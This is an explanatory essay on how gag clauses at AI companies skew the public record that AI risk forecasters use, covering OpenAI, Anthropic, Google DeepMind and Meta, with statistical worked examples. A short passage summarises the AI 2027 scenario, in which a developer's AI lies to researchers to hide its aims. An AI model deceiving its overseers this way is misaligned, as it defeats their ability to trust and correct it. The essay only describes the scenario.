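# How gag clauses bias the public record that AI risk forecasters rely on

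## What do gag clauses forbid, and how does insiders' testimony enter AI risk forecasts?

A gag clause is any contract term that stops a person from speaking about an employer. Employers in many industries use such terms, and some of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have put them in the papers that departing staff sign. This matters for AI risk forecasting, the attempt to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and when. Any such estimate depends partly on whether the companies test their systems properly, delay a release when tests go badly, and keep promises that cost them money. Forecasters have to judge this from the public record, meaning everything an outsider can read or hear about a company, including its own statements, leaks, court papers, official reports and press stories. Some of the most informative material in that record comes from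 former employees of AI companies, and their contracts partly determine which of them speak.

### The contracts

The most common gag clause is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal information the employer counts as confidential. Few people object when an NDA stops an engineer from publishing the company's source code, but the employer writes the definition of "confidential". *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper that argues for tighter US law, quotes an agreement used by the Weinstein Company, the film producer. It covered any "confidential, private, and/or non-public information" about the personal, social or business activities of the company and its executives. If an assistant saw an executive harass someone, that wording made what they saw confidential.

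A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say negative things about the employer, even true things that are already public. A former employee who has signed one could not write "my old company rushed its last release", even if every newspaper had reported it. Arnow-Richman and colleagues give an example from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs platform, whose clause protects the company's officers, directors, employees, investors and agents as well as the company. They class such clauses as an especially broad type of NDA, but the two are better kept apart, because an NDA covers secret information, while a non-disparagement clause covers unflattering information whether or not it is secret.

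A self-concealing clause forbids the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. A former employee bound by one may not tell a journalist that they signed anything when they left. According to Arnow-Richman and colleagues, NDAs often contain such a clause, which is one reason nobody has a good count of them. They cite estimates that between 33% and 57% of US workers are bound by an NDA or something similar. In computer and mathematical jobs, 73% of workers report having one.

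An equity threat is a warning that departing employees who refuse to sign an agreement, or who break it, may lose shares they have already earned or the right to sell them. An exit letter might tell a researcher to sign within two months or lose four years' worth of stock. The threat makes it expensive to refuse the agreement's other clauses, though it doesn't itself ban any statement. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, and if a company isn't publicly traded, employees can often sell those shares only when the company arranges a sale, so being excluded from the sale can hurt nearly as much as losing the shares.

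Employees usually sign an NDA at hiring, among the forms required to get the job. Staff handbooks or codes of conduct may widen it later, sometimes to cover conversations with co-workers. Non-disparagement clauses can appear both at hiring and when an employee leaves, in a separation agreement or as a condition of severance pay. Settlements of workplace disputes often contain gag clauses too. Many gag clauses have no end date.

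Severance gives leavers something new in return for promising silence, but a threat to their equity does not, because the shares were already part of their pay. New hires make the promise before they have anything to disclose, whereas leavers know exactly what it covers. The leavers with the most to tell therefore have the most reason to resist signing an exit agreement, and the company has the most reason to press them to sign.

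### Safety culture

Forecasters most want evidence from former employees about safety culture, which is how an organisation weighs, reports and acts on risks in practice, as distinct from its written policies. For example, a company may publish a rule that any engineer can halt a release on safety grounds, but its safety culture includes how it actually treats engineers who try to do so.

Outsiders can read the rule, but they can't see a manager decide that a worrying test result can wait until after the launch. Often the decisive event is an omission, such as a test that nobody ran, which leaves no document to leak. A company's accident record doesn't quickly show whether it is careful either, because a careless company may go years without a serious accident, especially if only future, more capable systems could cause one.

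The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies from a US nonprofit, acknowledges in its limitations section that a focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture, that the institute has to assume official company reports are truthful, and that weak disclosure is hard to tell apart from weak practice. The institute describes something close to a direct measurement of safety culture, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the nine companies contain no such survey, which leaves insiders' testimony as the remaining evidence.

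### What happens to an estimate when some people keep quiet

Suppose 100 people eat at a restaurant and 40 of them are unhappy with it. One in ten of each group posts a review, so the review site has six good reviews and four bad ones, and a reader can correctly infer that 40% of diners were unhappy. Now suppose the owner offers a refund to any unhappy diner who promises not to post, and three of the four who would have complained accept. The site then has six good reviews and one bad one, and the reader concludes that about 14% of diners were unhappy.

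All seven of those reviews are honest. The mistake comes from selection bias, the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones.

A useful quantity here is the speaking rate, the probability that a person who holds a given view states it in public. Before the refunds, happy and unhappy diners both had a speaking rate of 10%. Afterwards the happy rate stayed at 10% and the unhappy rate fell to 2.5%. The effect on the record follows a simple rule:

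odds of bad to good reviews on the site = true odds of unhappy to happy diners × (speaking rate of the unhappy ÷ speaking rate of the happy)

With the restaurant's numbers, that is 40:60 multiplied by one quarter, or 1:6. The balance of the reviews depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the owner paid happy and unhappy diners alike to stay off the site, there would be fewer reviews, but their balance would, on average, be right. An NDA is somewhat like that, since it covers flattering secrets as well as damaging ones, though the company can publish the flattering ones itself. A non-disparagement clause is like the refund because it holds back only criticism.

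Statisticians say, a little misleadingly, that data are "missing at random" when their absence depends only on things the analyst can see. Suppose a restaurant has 100 diners, 50 at lunch, of whom 10 are unhappy, and 50 at dinner, of whom 30 are unhappy. Whether or not they liked the food, 20% of lunch diners and 10% of dinner diners post a review. The review site then has 15 reviews, five of them bad, which suggests that a third of diners were unhappy. But an analyst who knows that the two meals drew equal crowds can work out the unhappy share for each (20% at lunch, 60% at dinner) and average them to recover the true figure of 40%.

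Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the missing value itself, as when a review is missing because it is critical. The refunds remove reviews in this way. Sorting the reviews by meal, date or age of diner will not help, because the missing reviews in every group are complaints. The seven surviving reviews look exactly like those of a better restaurant where one diner in seven was unhappy and nobody got a refund, so an analyst cannot tell the two restaurants apart from the site alone. Any statistical correction needs either outside information, such as the owner's refund ledger, or an assumption in its place.

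### Testimony as evidence that a company will keep its promises

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities, and to adding safeguards or holding back if the tests go badly. To forecast the risk of catastrophe, forecasters must therefore estimate how likely a company is to keep these commitments when a rival is about to overtake it.

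This example, with invented figures, shows roughly how insider testimony could enter a forecast. A forecaster thinks it 60% likely that a company's safety culture is sound. A sound company would keep a costly pledge 80% of the time, and an unsound one 30% of the time, so the probability that the pledge holds is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. Two former employees then describe managers waving through failed tests, and the forecaster lowers the probability of a sound culture to 30%. The probability that the pledge holds falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%. If the two employees had signed non-disparagement clauses and obeyed them, both estimates would have stayed at 60%, and the forecaster would not have known that anything was missing.

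Published work seldom estimates the probability that AI developers will keep their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems approach danger thresholds. Its reviewers responded with lower confidence and harsher comments, but did not estimate how likely the companies are to keep the remaining pledges. They needed no insider to find the changes, because the companies' successive frameworks are public.

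The documents do not show whether a company obeys the version in force. OpenAI itself supplied evidence on one such point when it disclosed that outside testing of a model had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company told the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to its internal use, so OpenAI's disclosure let reviewers discuss a fault that they could not look for at other companies.

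*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 as its best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, shows how a company could evade a safety commitment without technically breaking it. OpenBrain, the invented company leading the AI race, has agreed to share its models with the British government's AI testing body before deployment, but it then defines deployment as external deployment only. It keeps using a powerful system internally without the British knowing. A single storyline cannot show how likely this is, but it does describe a specific way a pledge might fail, and people who have watched such definitions being drafted are well placed to supply such details.

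### Testimony inside a published grade

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. Many forecasters and journalists will encounter insider testimony through these letter grades.

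Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to managers, regulators or the public. One measures how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, and only Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs. Another scores the policy's quality from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, including whether it explicitly states that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. On that item, Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7, and the other six companies 0.

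Insiders' testimony itself enters through the remaining indicator, on reporting culture and track record. The institute collected information on documented whistleblowing cases, the use and enforcement of NDAs and non-disparagement agreements, signals from leadership, leaks, and safety-related departures, and asked reviewers to give double weight to evidence from the past 24 months. Meta's written policy averaged 4.7 out of 10, not far below OpenAI's 5.4, but reviewers marked the company down because it was "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" against a former director. Meta received a D+ for governance.

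The institute treats missing evidence differently depending on the indicator. On policy quality, a company gets 0 points if there is no information. That is harsh but defensible, since a company can end the penalty at any time by publishing its policy. On track record, the institute notes only that there is no public or media record of whistleblower incidents, NDA disputes or leaks at DeepSeek and Z.ai of China and Mistral of France. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance, but they had also published no whistleblowing policy, so we can't tell from the grade how the panel interpreted the lack of reported incidents.

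The institute's notes on best practice include few public leaks, on the reasoning that a healthy company deals with problems internally, and no credible retaliation cases in two years. A company could meet both standards by having an excellent safety culture or by having gag clauses that worked perfectly. Meta lost credit because a former director published a memoir and the fight over it reached the press. If she had kept quiet, the panel would have had one less reason to mark Meta down. Grading this way can penalize a company for disclosures that a more effective gag clause would have prevented.

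### Forecasters who are leavers themselves

Testimony can also enter a forecast without passing through the public record when the forecaster used to work at one of the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worked at OpenAI as a governance researcher on scenario planning. The introduction to *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the scenario's inputs, along with trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. It doesn't weight these inputs, so readers can't tell how much the experience at OpenAI changed the scenario.

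Other insiders also contributed to the scenario. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and past players of the exercise include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. These exercises let current employees show how they think a company would behave without making a statement about their own. This gives them a limited way around a non-disparagement clause, but outsiders cannot check what information the scenario gained from it.

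The AI Futures Project's scenario also predicts whether insiders will speak out. In May 2027, as OpenBrain tightens security for a defence contract, it removes staff who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle. Later, researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its hidden aims. The discovery leaks to the public shortly before the story splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on. For a forecaster who accepts this picture, gag clauses affect both what outsiders know today and whether a warning would get out at the critical moment.

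A sceptic can fairly discount forecasts by people who quit a company over its conduct, since they are unlikely to be typical of those who worked there. But Kokotajlo was interested in dramatic AI futures before he joined OpenAI, having published a scenario for the years to 2026 in August 2021. The biographies of the four other people credited on *AI 2027* mention no work at OpenAI or its main rivals. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) also note in *AISN #77* that the AI Futures Project has a newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, so the project is not a one-off effort by a disgruntled group.

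Forecasters without insider experience can interview insiders. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would happen if AI took over AI research. Questions about the speed of research give interviewees little reason to criticize their employers, so a non-disparagement clause should matter less here than an NDA, which can stop interviewees from citing the internal results behind their opinions. With only five interviewees, a single refusal could change the overall findings.

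Kokotajlo could publish his criticisms because he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned in 2024. By refusing, he risked losing millions of dollars in equity, according to the introduction to an interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. A colleague with the same experience and worries who had signed could not have published the same criticisms without breaking the agreement.

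## Which gag clauses have AI companies used, and who is still bound?

### OpenAI's exit agreement

The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign was part of OpenAI's standard departure paperwork, and until May 2024 hardly anyone outside the company knew what was in it. In the middle of that month, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who ran the team working on control of smarter-than-human AI jointly with Sutskever. Sutskever left with a friendly message, Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and other former staff were saying nothing. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a report for the news site Vox. She had seen the exit agreement, and it contained all four kinds of gag clause.

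The agreement had an NDA and a non-disparagement clause that lasted for the rest of the signer's life. Signers also broke the agreement if they acknowledged that the NDA existed. Departing employees who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned by staying long enough. At a startup, those shares can be worth far more than the salary.

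*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, quotes a term requiring the signer to "now and forever keep the terms and monetary settlement amount" of the agreement completely confidential. The post first read a separate non-interference term as a ban on anything that would harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the term was only meant to stop departing employees from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. The post records his objection but doesn't settle the question. If the broad reading were right, signers would still have been barred from damaging criticism after the non-disparagement clause was deleted, since such criticism harms the business.

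Piper's second Vox report, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of company papers. In one separation letter, OpenAI told leavers with vested units, its form of equity, that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and OpenAI put the gag clauses in the same document. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. When one leaver asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that OpenAI was doing things by the book. Under this pressure, most leavers signed.

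One person who refused to sign hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed its threat. Instead of saying it could cancel his units, it told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". These company-arranged sales were the only chance staff had to sell their units.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a departing employee holds $2 million in vested units and sees a 10% chance of losing them by refusing to sign. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

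Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing. He wrote that he had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum by not signing. OpenAI has since said that it never took away anyone's vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. If so, he may have lost nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that when he decided.

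### What OpenAI said, and whom it released

OpenAI first responded to Piper after she had published her report. It said it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Her sources inside the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and apologised. He said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

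The leaked papers make this hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those documents let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who could take part in tender offers. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. But the power to punish people who left was written into the holding company's founding documents, not just added by someone in personnel. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

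On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing people who had already signed them. It told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement". In a fuller statement, it released all former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The fuller statement would cover someone who had negotiated unusual wording that still bound only the employee, but the statement to Vox might not.

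Under a mutual clause, the leaver promises not to criticise OpenAI, and OpenAI promises not to criticise the leaver. There is some logic in keeping these agreements in force, because a one-sided release would free the leaver but still bar OpenAI from criticising them. But an employee needs bargaining power to get a mutual clause, and the people with that power are mostly senior. The exception for mutual clauses therefore probably covers some of the leavers who had seen the most.

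One former employee described another gap in OpenAI's release in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The release had lifted the non-disparagement clause but, as far as they could tell, not the clause requiring them to keep the agreement secret. They could now criticise the company, but did not think they could say "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement". They asked the human resources department for permission and spoke about the release only after getting it. They did not know whether other former employees were staying silent for the same reason.

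*OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong discussion, raises the possibility that OpenAI released only some of its former staff. Bloomberg had confirmed that the company was releasing former staff from one-way agreements, but nobody had confirmed that every leaver got the email. OpenAI could have left out its best-known safety researchers without making Bloomberg's report false, and those researchers would not have been free to say so. I think this worry is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had made its promise publicly and would have had great trouble suing a leaver for criticism after that. Still, a nervous leaver who had not received the email might not want to risk a lawsuit, and the release never covered the ordinary NDA.

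### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and The Washington Post reported on their letter on 13 July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities law violations to it.

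Piper had described a gag on public criticism, but the whistleblowers complained about terms that would also have kept evidence from officials. Officials can demand documents and impose fines, and their findings often enter the public record later. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

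### Anthropic's severance agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they had to keep secret. He said he knew this from private information he could not share. An Anthropic employee replied that they had read their own contract carefully before signing and again that week, and had found no such clause. Another user pointed out that this proved little, since OpenAI's clause came with the papers staff got on leaving, so its current staff would not have seen it either.

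Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's cofounders, confirmed in the same thread that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He called the terms standard, but said that using them routinely conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind, said he had signed one of these agreements.

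So Habryka was right about the clauses, and the Anthropic employee was right that their own contract had none. Anthropic put much less pressure on leavers to sign than OpenAI did, because those who refused would lose only their severance pay, which was an extra, and would keep their shares. Severance can still matter a great deal to someone without another job.

McCandlish promised people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. This leaves the clause in the contract, and a former employee who wants to criticise how Anthropic treats its staff, or which customers it takes on, cannot be sure that the company would class this as a safety concern.

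### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind attached its gag clause to the job itself. The case came to light through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through electricity grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported her resignation that October and contrasted it with other recent resignations over the fear that AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to things Google was already doing, above all its military contracts with the United States and Israel.

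She spoke out even though her contract barred her from doing so for life. She had always been prepared to be fired for her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". After she made the contract's terms public, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some of them had evidently not had the clause in mind while working under it, which is easy when it was signed before the first day of work.

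The Washington Post reported the story on 3 November 2026, after reviewing an employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Existing employees' contracts did not change. A spokesperson also said that "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", which The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes with some scorn.

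Google staff still care about the clause in their old contracts, even though executives have said the company doesn't enforce it. One reason is that the clause is in a signed contract that runs for life, while executives and policies change. A court might well hold Google to the assurance, but a former employee could only find that out by being sued by one of the most valuable companies in the world. The assurance also covers only people who have already left, so it doesn't help those who want to speak while they still work there. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion group about the clause. One of them told the Post that if Google can't enforce it, then "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

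British law already limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void insofar as it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. The protection is strongest for reports to the employer or a regulator and much narrower for statements to the press. It doesn't cover mere disapproval. An engineer who thinks her company should not sell AI to armies may have no wrongdoing to report, so the clause can still stop her from criticising the company.

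This also helps explain how Google scored 9 out of 10 for its policy on gag clauses and whistleblowing in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, less than four months before its London staff protested against a lifetime ban on criticism. The score can still be accurate, since the policy protects reports of safety problems and the clause bans all other criticism. A forecaster who read only the score would have overestimated how freely people at Google DeepMind could talk.

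The latest news is from 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively. Steinhorn credits Liguori's campaign. The London office, with about 1,200 employees, was also about to vote on whether to form a union, which gave management another reason to avoid a fight. Steinhorn relies on interviews with Liguori and with employees who support the union, and does not report that any contract had been amended.

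Liguori also told Steinhorn that her research had found no other frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models) with such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. That may be true of contracts in force today, but OpenAI's old agreement was harsher, since it lasted just as long and also put the signer's equity at risk. Such a comparison can also only include disclosed clauses.

### Meta and xAI

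Meta stands out for taking legal action to enforce its non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir that lowered Meta's score in the index, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book under a clause in her 2017 severance agreement. Meta says she owes $50,000 for each material breach. The book is mostly about politics and management at a social media company and contains little about Meta's AI safety testing. The case still matters for AI because anyone leaving Meta's AI teams with a similar agreement now knows that the company is willing to enforce it.

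Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It may have no gag clauses beyond the usual NDA, or it may have a clause forbidding any mention of the clause itself that everyone has obeyed. Outsiders cannot tell which, as they could not at OpenAI before May 2024.

### The companies' case

The best argument for gag clauses is that they protect trade secrets. AI companies compete on training methods that researchers still remember when they leave, often for a rival. Nando de Freitas, for example, left a director post at DeepMind and later led AI work at Microsoft. Hardly anyone disputes that a company may stop such people from sharing its methods, and Piper herself grants that NDAs are not unusual in Silicon Valley.

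A company doesn't need a non-disparagement clause to protect confidential information. A former employee can say "the managers ignored us" without revealing anything about how the models work. But criticism and disclosure overlap when a critic has to supply evidence. "They released it although it failed the biosecurity test" criticizes the company and also discloses an internal test result. A company can reasonably fear that a public dispute will push its critics to prove their claims with confidential documents, and a non-disparagement clause prevents this. However, the clause also stops all the criticism that would have revealed nothing confidential.

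Companies also want protection from unfair attacks. People may believe a former employee with a grudge because that person worked there, and the company often can't respond without discussing the person's record or its own secrets. Defamation law covers false statements of fact, but it is slow and offers little protection against unfair opinions. A mutual non-disparagement clause addresses the concern in a more balanced way because it also protects the departing employee's reputation. As Steinhorn describes it, DeepMind's clause covers any negative opinion, however fair. "Criticism is not disparagement," Liguori told her, but a contract that bans negative opinions covers both.

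Another defense is that such terms are common practice. Google has used it for DeepMind's non-competes, which temporarily bar leavers from working for rivals. When de Freitas complained about them, the company answered that its contracts were in line with the market, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. McCandlish likewise described Anthropic's severance terms as standard. An employer that pays severance usually wants a clean end to the relationship, and the leaver gets money they weren't owed. If both sides know what they are signing, the trade is fair between them, but people who might have learned something from the leaver have no say in it.

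OpenAI's old agreement doesn't fit this defence, because the company gave nothing new in return. One commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that this made it unenforceable. Under general contract law, a new obligation needs a new promise from the other side, and staff had been told at hiring only that they would have to sign a "general release" on leaving. A general release normally covers lawsuits, so a new employee had no reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ. Even if the argument is right, a departing employee with seven days to decide would have risked their savings by relying on it.

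The companies have also weakened their own case by giving way so quickly. OpenAI dropped its clause within a week of Piper's first report, Anthropic said its clause conflicted with its mission, and Google has stopped putting the restriction into new contracts. They might have done this because the bad publicity outweighed the benefit of the clauses. But it is hard to believe that any of them thought the clauses were essential to its business.

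### Where the clauses stood in December 2026

| Company | Clause | When signed | What was at stake | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard exit agreement | NDA, lifetime non-disparagement clause and self-concealing clause | On leaving, until May 2024 | All vested equity, or the right to sell it | OpenAI released signers from the non-disparagement clause in 2024; the NDA remains, and at least one leaver thought the self-concealing clause did too |
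| OpenAI, mutual agreements | Non-disparagement clause binding both sides | On leaving | Not public | OpenAI left these out of its 2024 release |
| Anthropic | Non-disparagement clause, with unclear secrecy terms in some agreements | With severance; at hiring in some countries outside the US | Severance pay, but not vested equity | Anthropic began removing it from standard agreements in June 2024 and promised not to enforce old ones against safety concerns |
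| Google DeepMind, London | Lifetime non-disparagement clause | At hiring | A possible lawsuit | New contracts omit it and old ones keep it; Google says that it does not enforce it against leavers and is reportedly looking to amend old contracts |
| Meta | Non-disparagement clause (the Wynn-Williams case) | With severance, in 2017 | $50,000 for each material breach, by Meta's account | Meta was still enforcing it as of the July 2026 index |
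| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

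## Which way do gag clauses bias the public record?

None of these contracts stops departing employees from praising the company. A researcher who thought the safety team did good work can post about it on the day they leave, and the company will probably share the post. As with the restaurant's refunds, only critics become less likely to speak, so companies that use gag clauses look better than they otherwise would.

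*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines this mechanism among ordinary employers, using reviews from Glassdoor, a site where workers rate places they have worked. When workers keep bad experiences to themselves, a bad employer can "pool" its reputation with better ones. Some criticism also disappears after publication. A former intern at a large technology company talked on a podcast about the racism she met there, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down.

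Sockin and colleagues attribute the good reputations of employers with strict NDAs to suppressed criticism, because reviews turned more negative when three US states narrowed what NDAs could cover. They also considered that these employers might deserve their reputations, since a firm that keeps its trade secrets may earn more and treat its staff better.

### Two companies with the same number of critics

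Suppose two companies, A and B, each have 100 former employees. Ten of A's have serious safety concerns, and 40 of B's do. If each worried former employee has a 20% chance of speaking out, we should expect about 2 public critics of A (10 × 0.2) and 8 of B (40 × 0.2), and outsiders would rightly conclude that B has the bigger problem. If B then adds a gag clause to its exit papers and the chance of speaking out falls to 5% there, we should expect B to have about 2 critics (40 × 0.05), the same as A.

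Suppose a forecaster sees 2 critics of B and wants to know whether 10 or 40 of its leavers are worried. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of fairly rare events, gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* critics when the expected number is *m*:

probability = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With 2 critics, the probability is e^(−m) × m² ÷ 2. The forecaster can calculate it for both hypotheses, once at the normal speaking rate and once at the lower one.

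| Assumed speaking rate at B | If 10 are worried | If 40 are worried | What 2 critics favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (ignoring the clause) | m = 2; e^(−2) × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.271 | m = 8; e^(−8) × 64 ÷ 2 = 0.0107 | 10 worried, by 0.271 ÷ 0.0107, or about 25 to 1 |
| 5% (allowing for the clause) | m = 0.5; e^(−0.5) × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0758 | m = 2; e^(−2) × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.271 | 40 worried, by 0.271 ÷ 0.0758, or about 3.6 to 1 |

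A forecaster who began undecided would end up 96% sure that B is as good as A if they ignored the clause, but 78% sure that B is the bad company if they allowed for it.

The exact odds depend on the Poisson assumption, which is only rough here. If each worried leaver independently has the same chance of speaking out, they are 47 to 1 and 3.7 to 1. But one resignation often sets off others, which makes the count more variable and weakens the evidence in both cases.

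If the clause is self-concealing, the forecaster doesn't know which row of the table applies. If they think B is as likely to have the clause as not, they should average the two rows. Two critics then favour the hypothesis of 10 worried leavers by only about 1.2 to 1, so the forecaster learns almost nothing from them.

The clause leaves even a forecaster who knows everything about it with weaker evidence. Without it, B would probably have had about 8 critics, which would have favoured the hypothesis of 40 worried leavers by about 160 to 1. With the clause, the best available odds are 3.6 to 1. Economists have found a similar effect in stock markets, where short-selling lets traders bet that a share will fall. *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information* (Diamond and Verrecchia, 1987) models a ban on short-selling. In its model, the ban keeps pessimists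 out without biasing prices upward, but prices adjust more slowly to private information, especially bad news. Similarly, forecasters who allow for gag clauses can avoid being fooled on average, but they find out later and with less certainty.

### Criticism that arrives late and without details

Stock analysts can be slow to publish bad news even when no contract silences them. They depend on company managers for information, and their own firms want those managers as clients, so a harsh report can damage both relationships. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) summarises a study by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien of 523 analysts covering 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to start covering a stock when they liked it and to drop it when they didn't, so their last published report on a dropped stock rarely contained the bad news. They were also slower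 to downgrade than to upgrade, with median intervals of 127 and 98 days. One explanation is that analysts with bad news wait to publish it until someone else has.

The delays at AI companies have been much longer. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifetime promises not to criticise it since at least 2017, about seven years before Piper's report. Wynn-Williams published her memoir of Facebook some eight years after her severance agreement, though the clause may not have been the only reason she waited. By the time an account like these comes out, the managers and the rules may have changed, and the company can say it has reformed. Forecasters trying to predict how the company will behave next year then get evidence that is years old.

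Criticism also becomes less specific. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later got a release from part of it. She pointed out in the comments on the same post that an NDA already forbids any criticism based on what former employees saw inside the company. That leaves those who are worried with mostly vague criticisms, such as that the company is moving too fast.

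Vague criticism is weak evidence because people leave careful companies with vague worries too. Suppose former employees of a careless company are ten times as likely as those of a careful one to say "managers released a model that had failed its biosecurity test", but only one and a half times as likely to say "they are moving too fast". A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that the company is careless would become 91% confident after hearing the specific statement, but only 60% confident after hearing the vague one.

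Fear of an employer can also lead people to leave out details about themselves. Glassdoor reviewers who post negative reviews are more likely to hide details such as their job title, so readers can't judge whether they were in a position to know. Reviewers have some reason to be careful, since over 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote reviews, mostly without success.

### Why the loudest testimony can be too alarming

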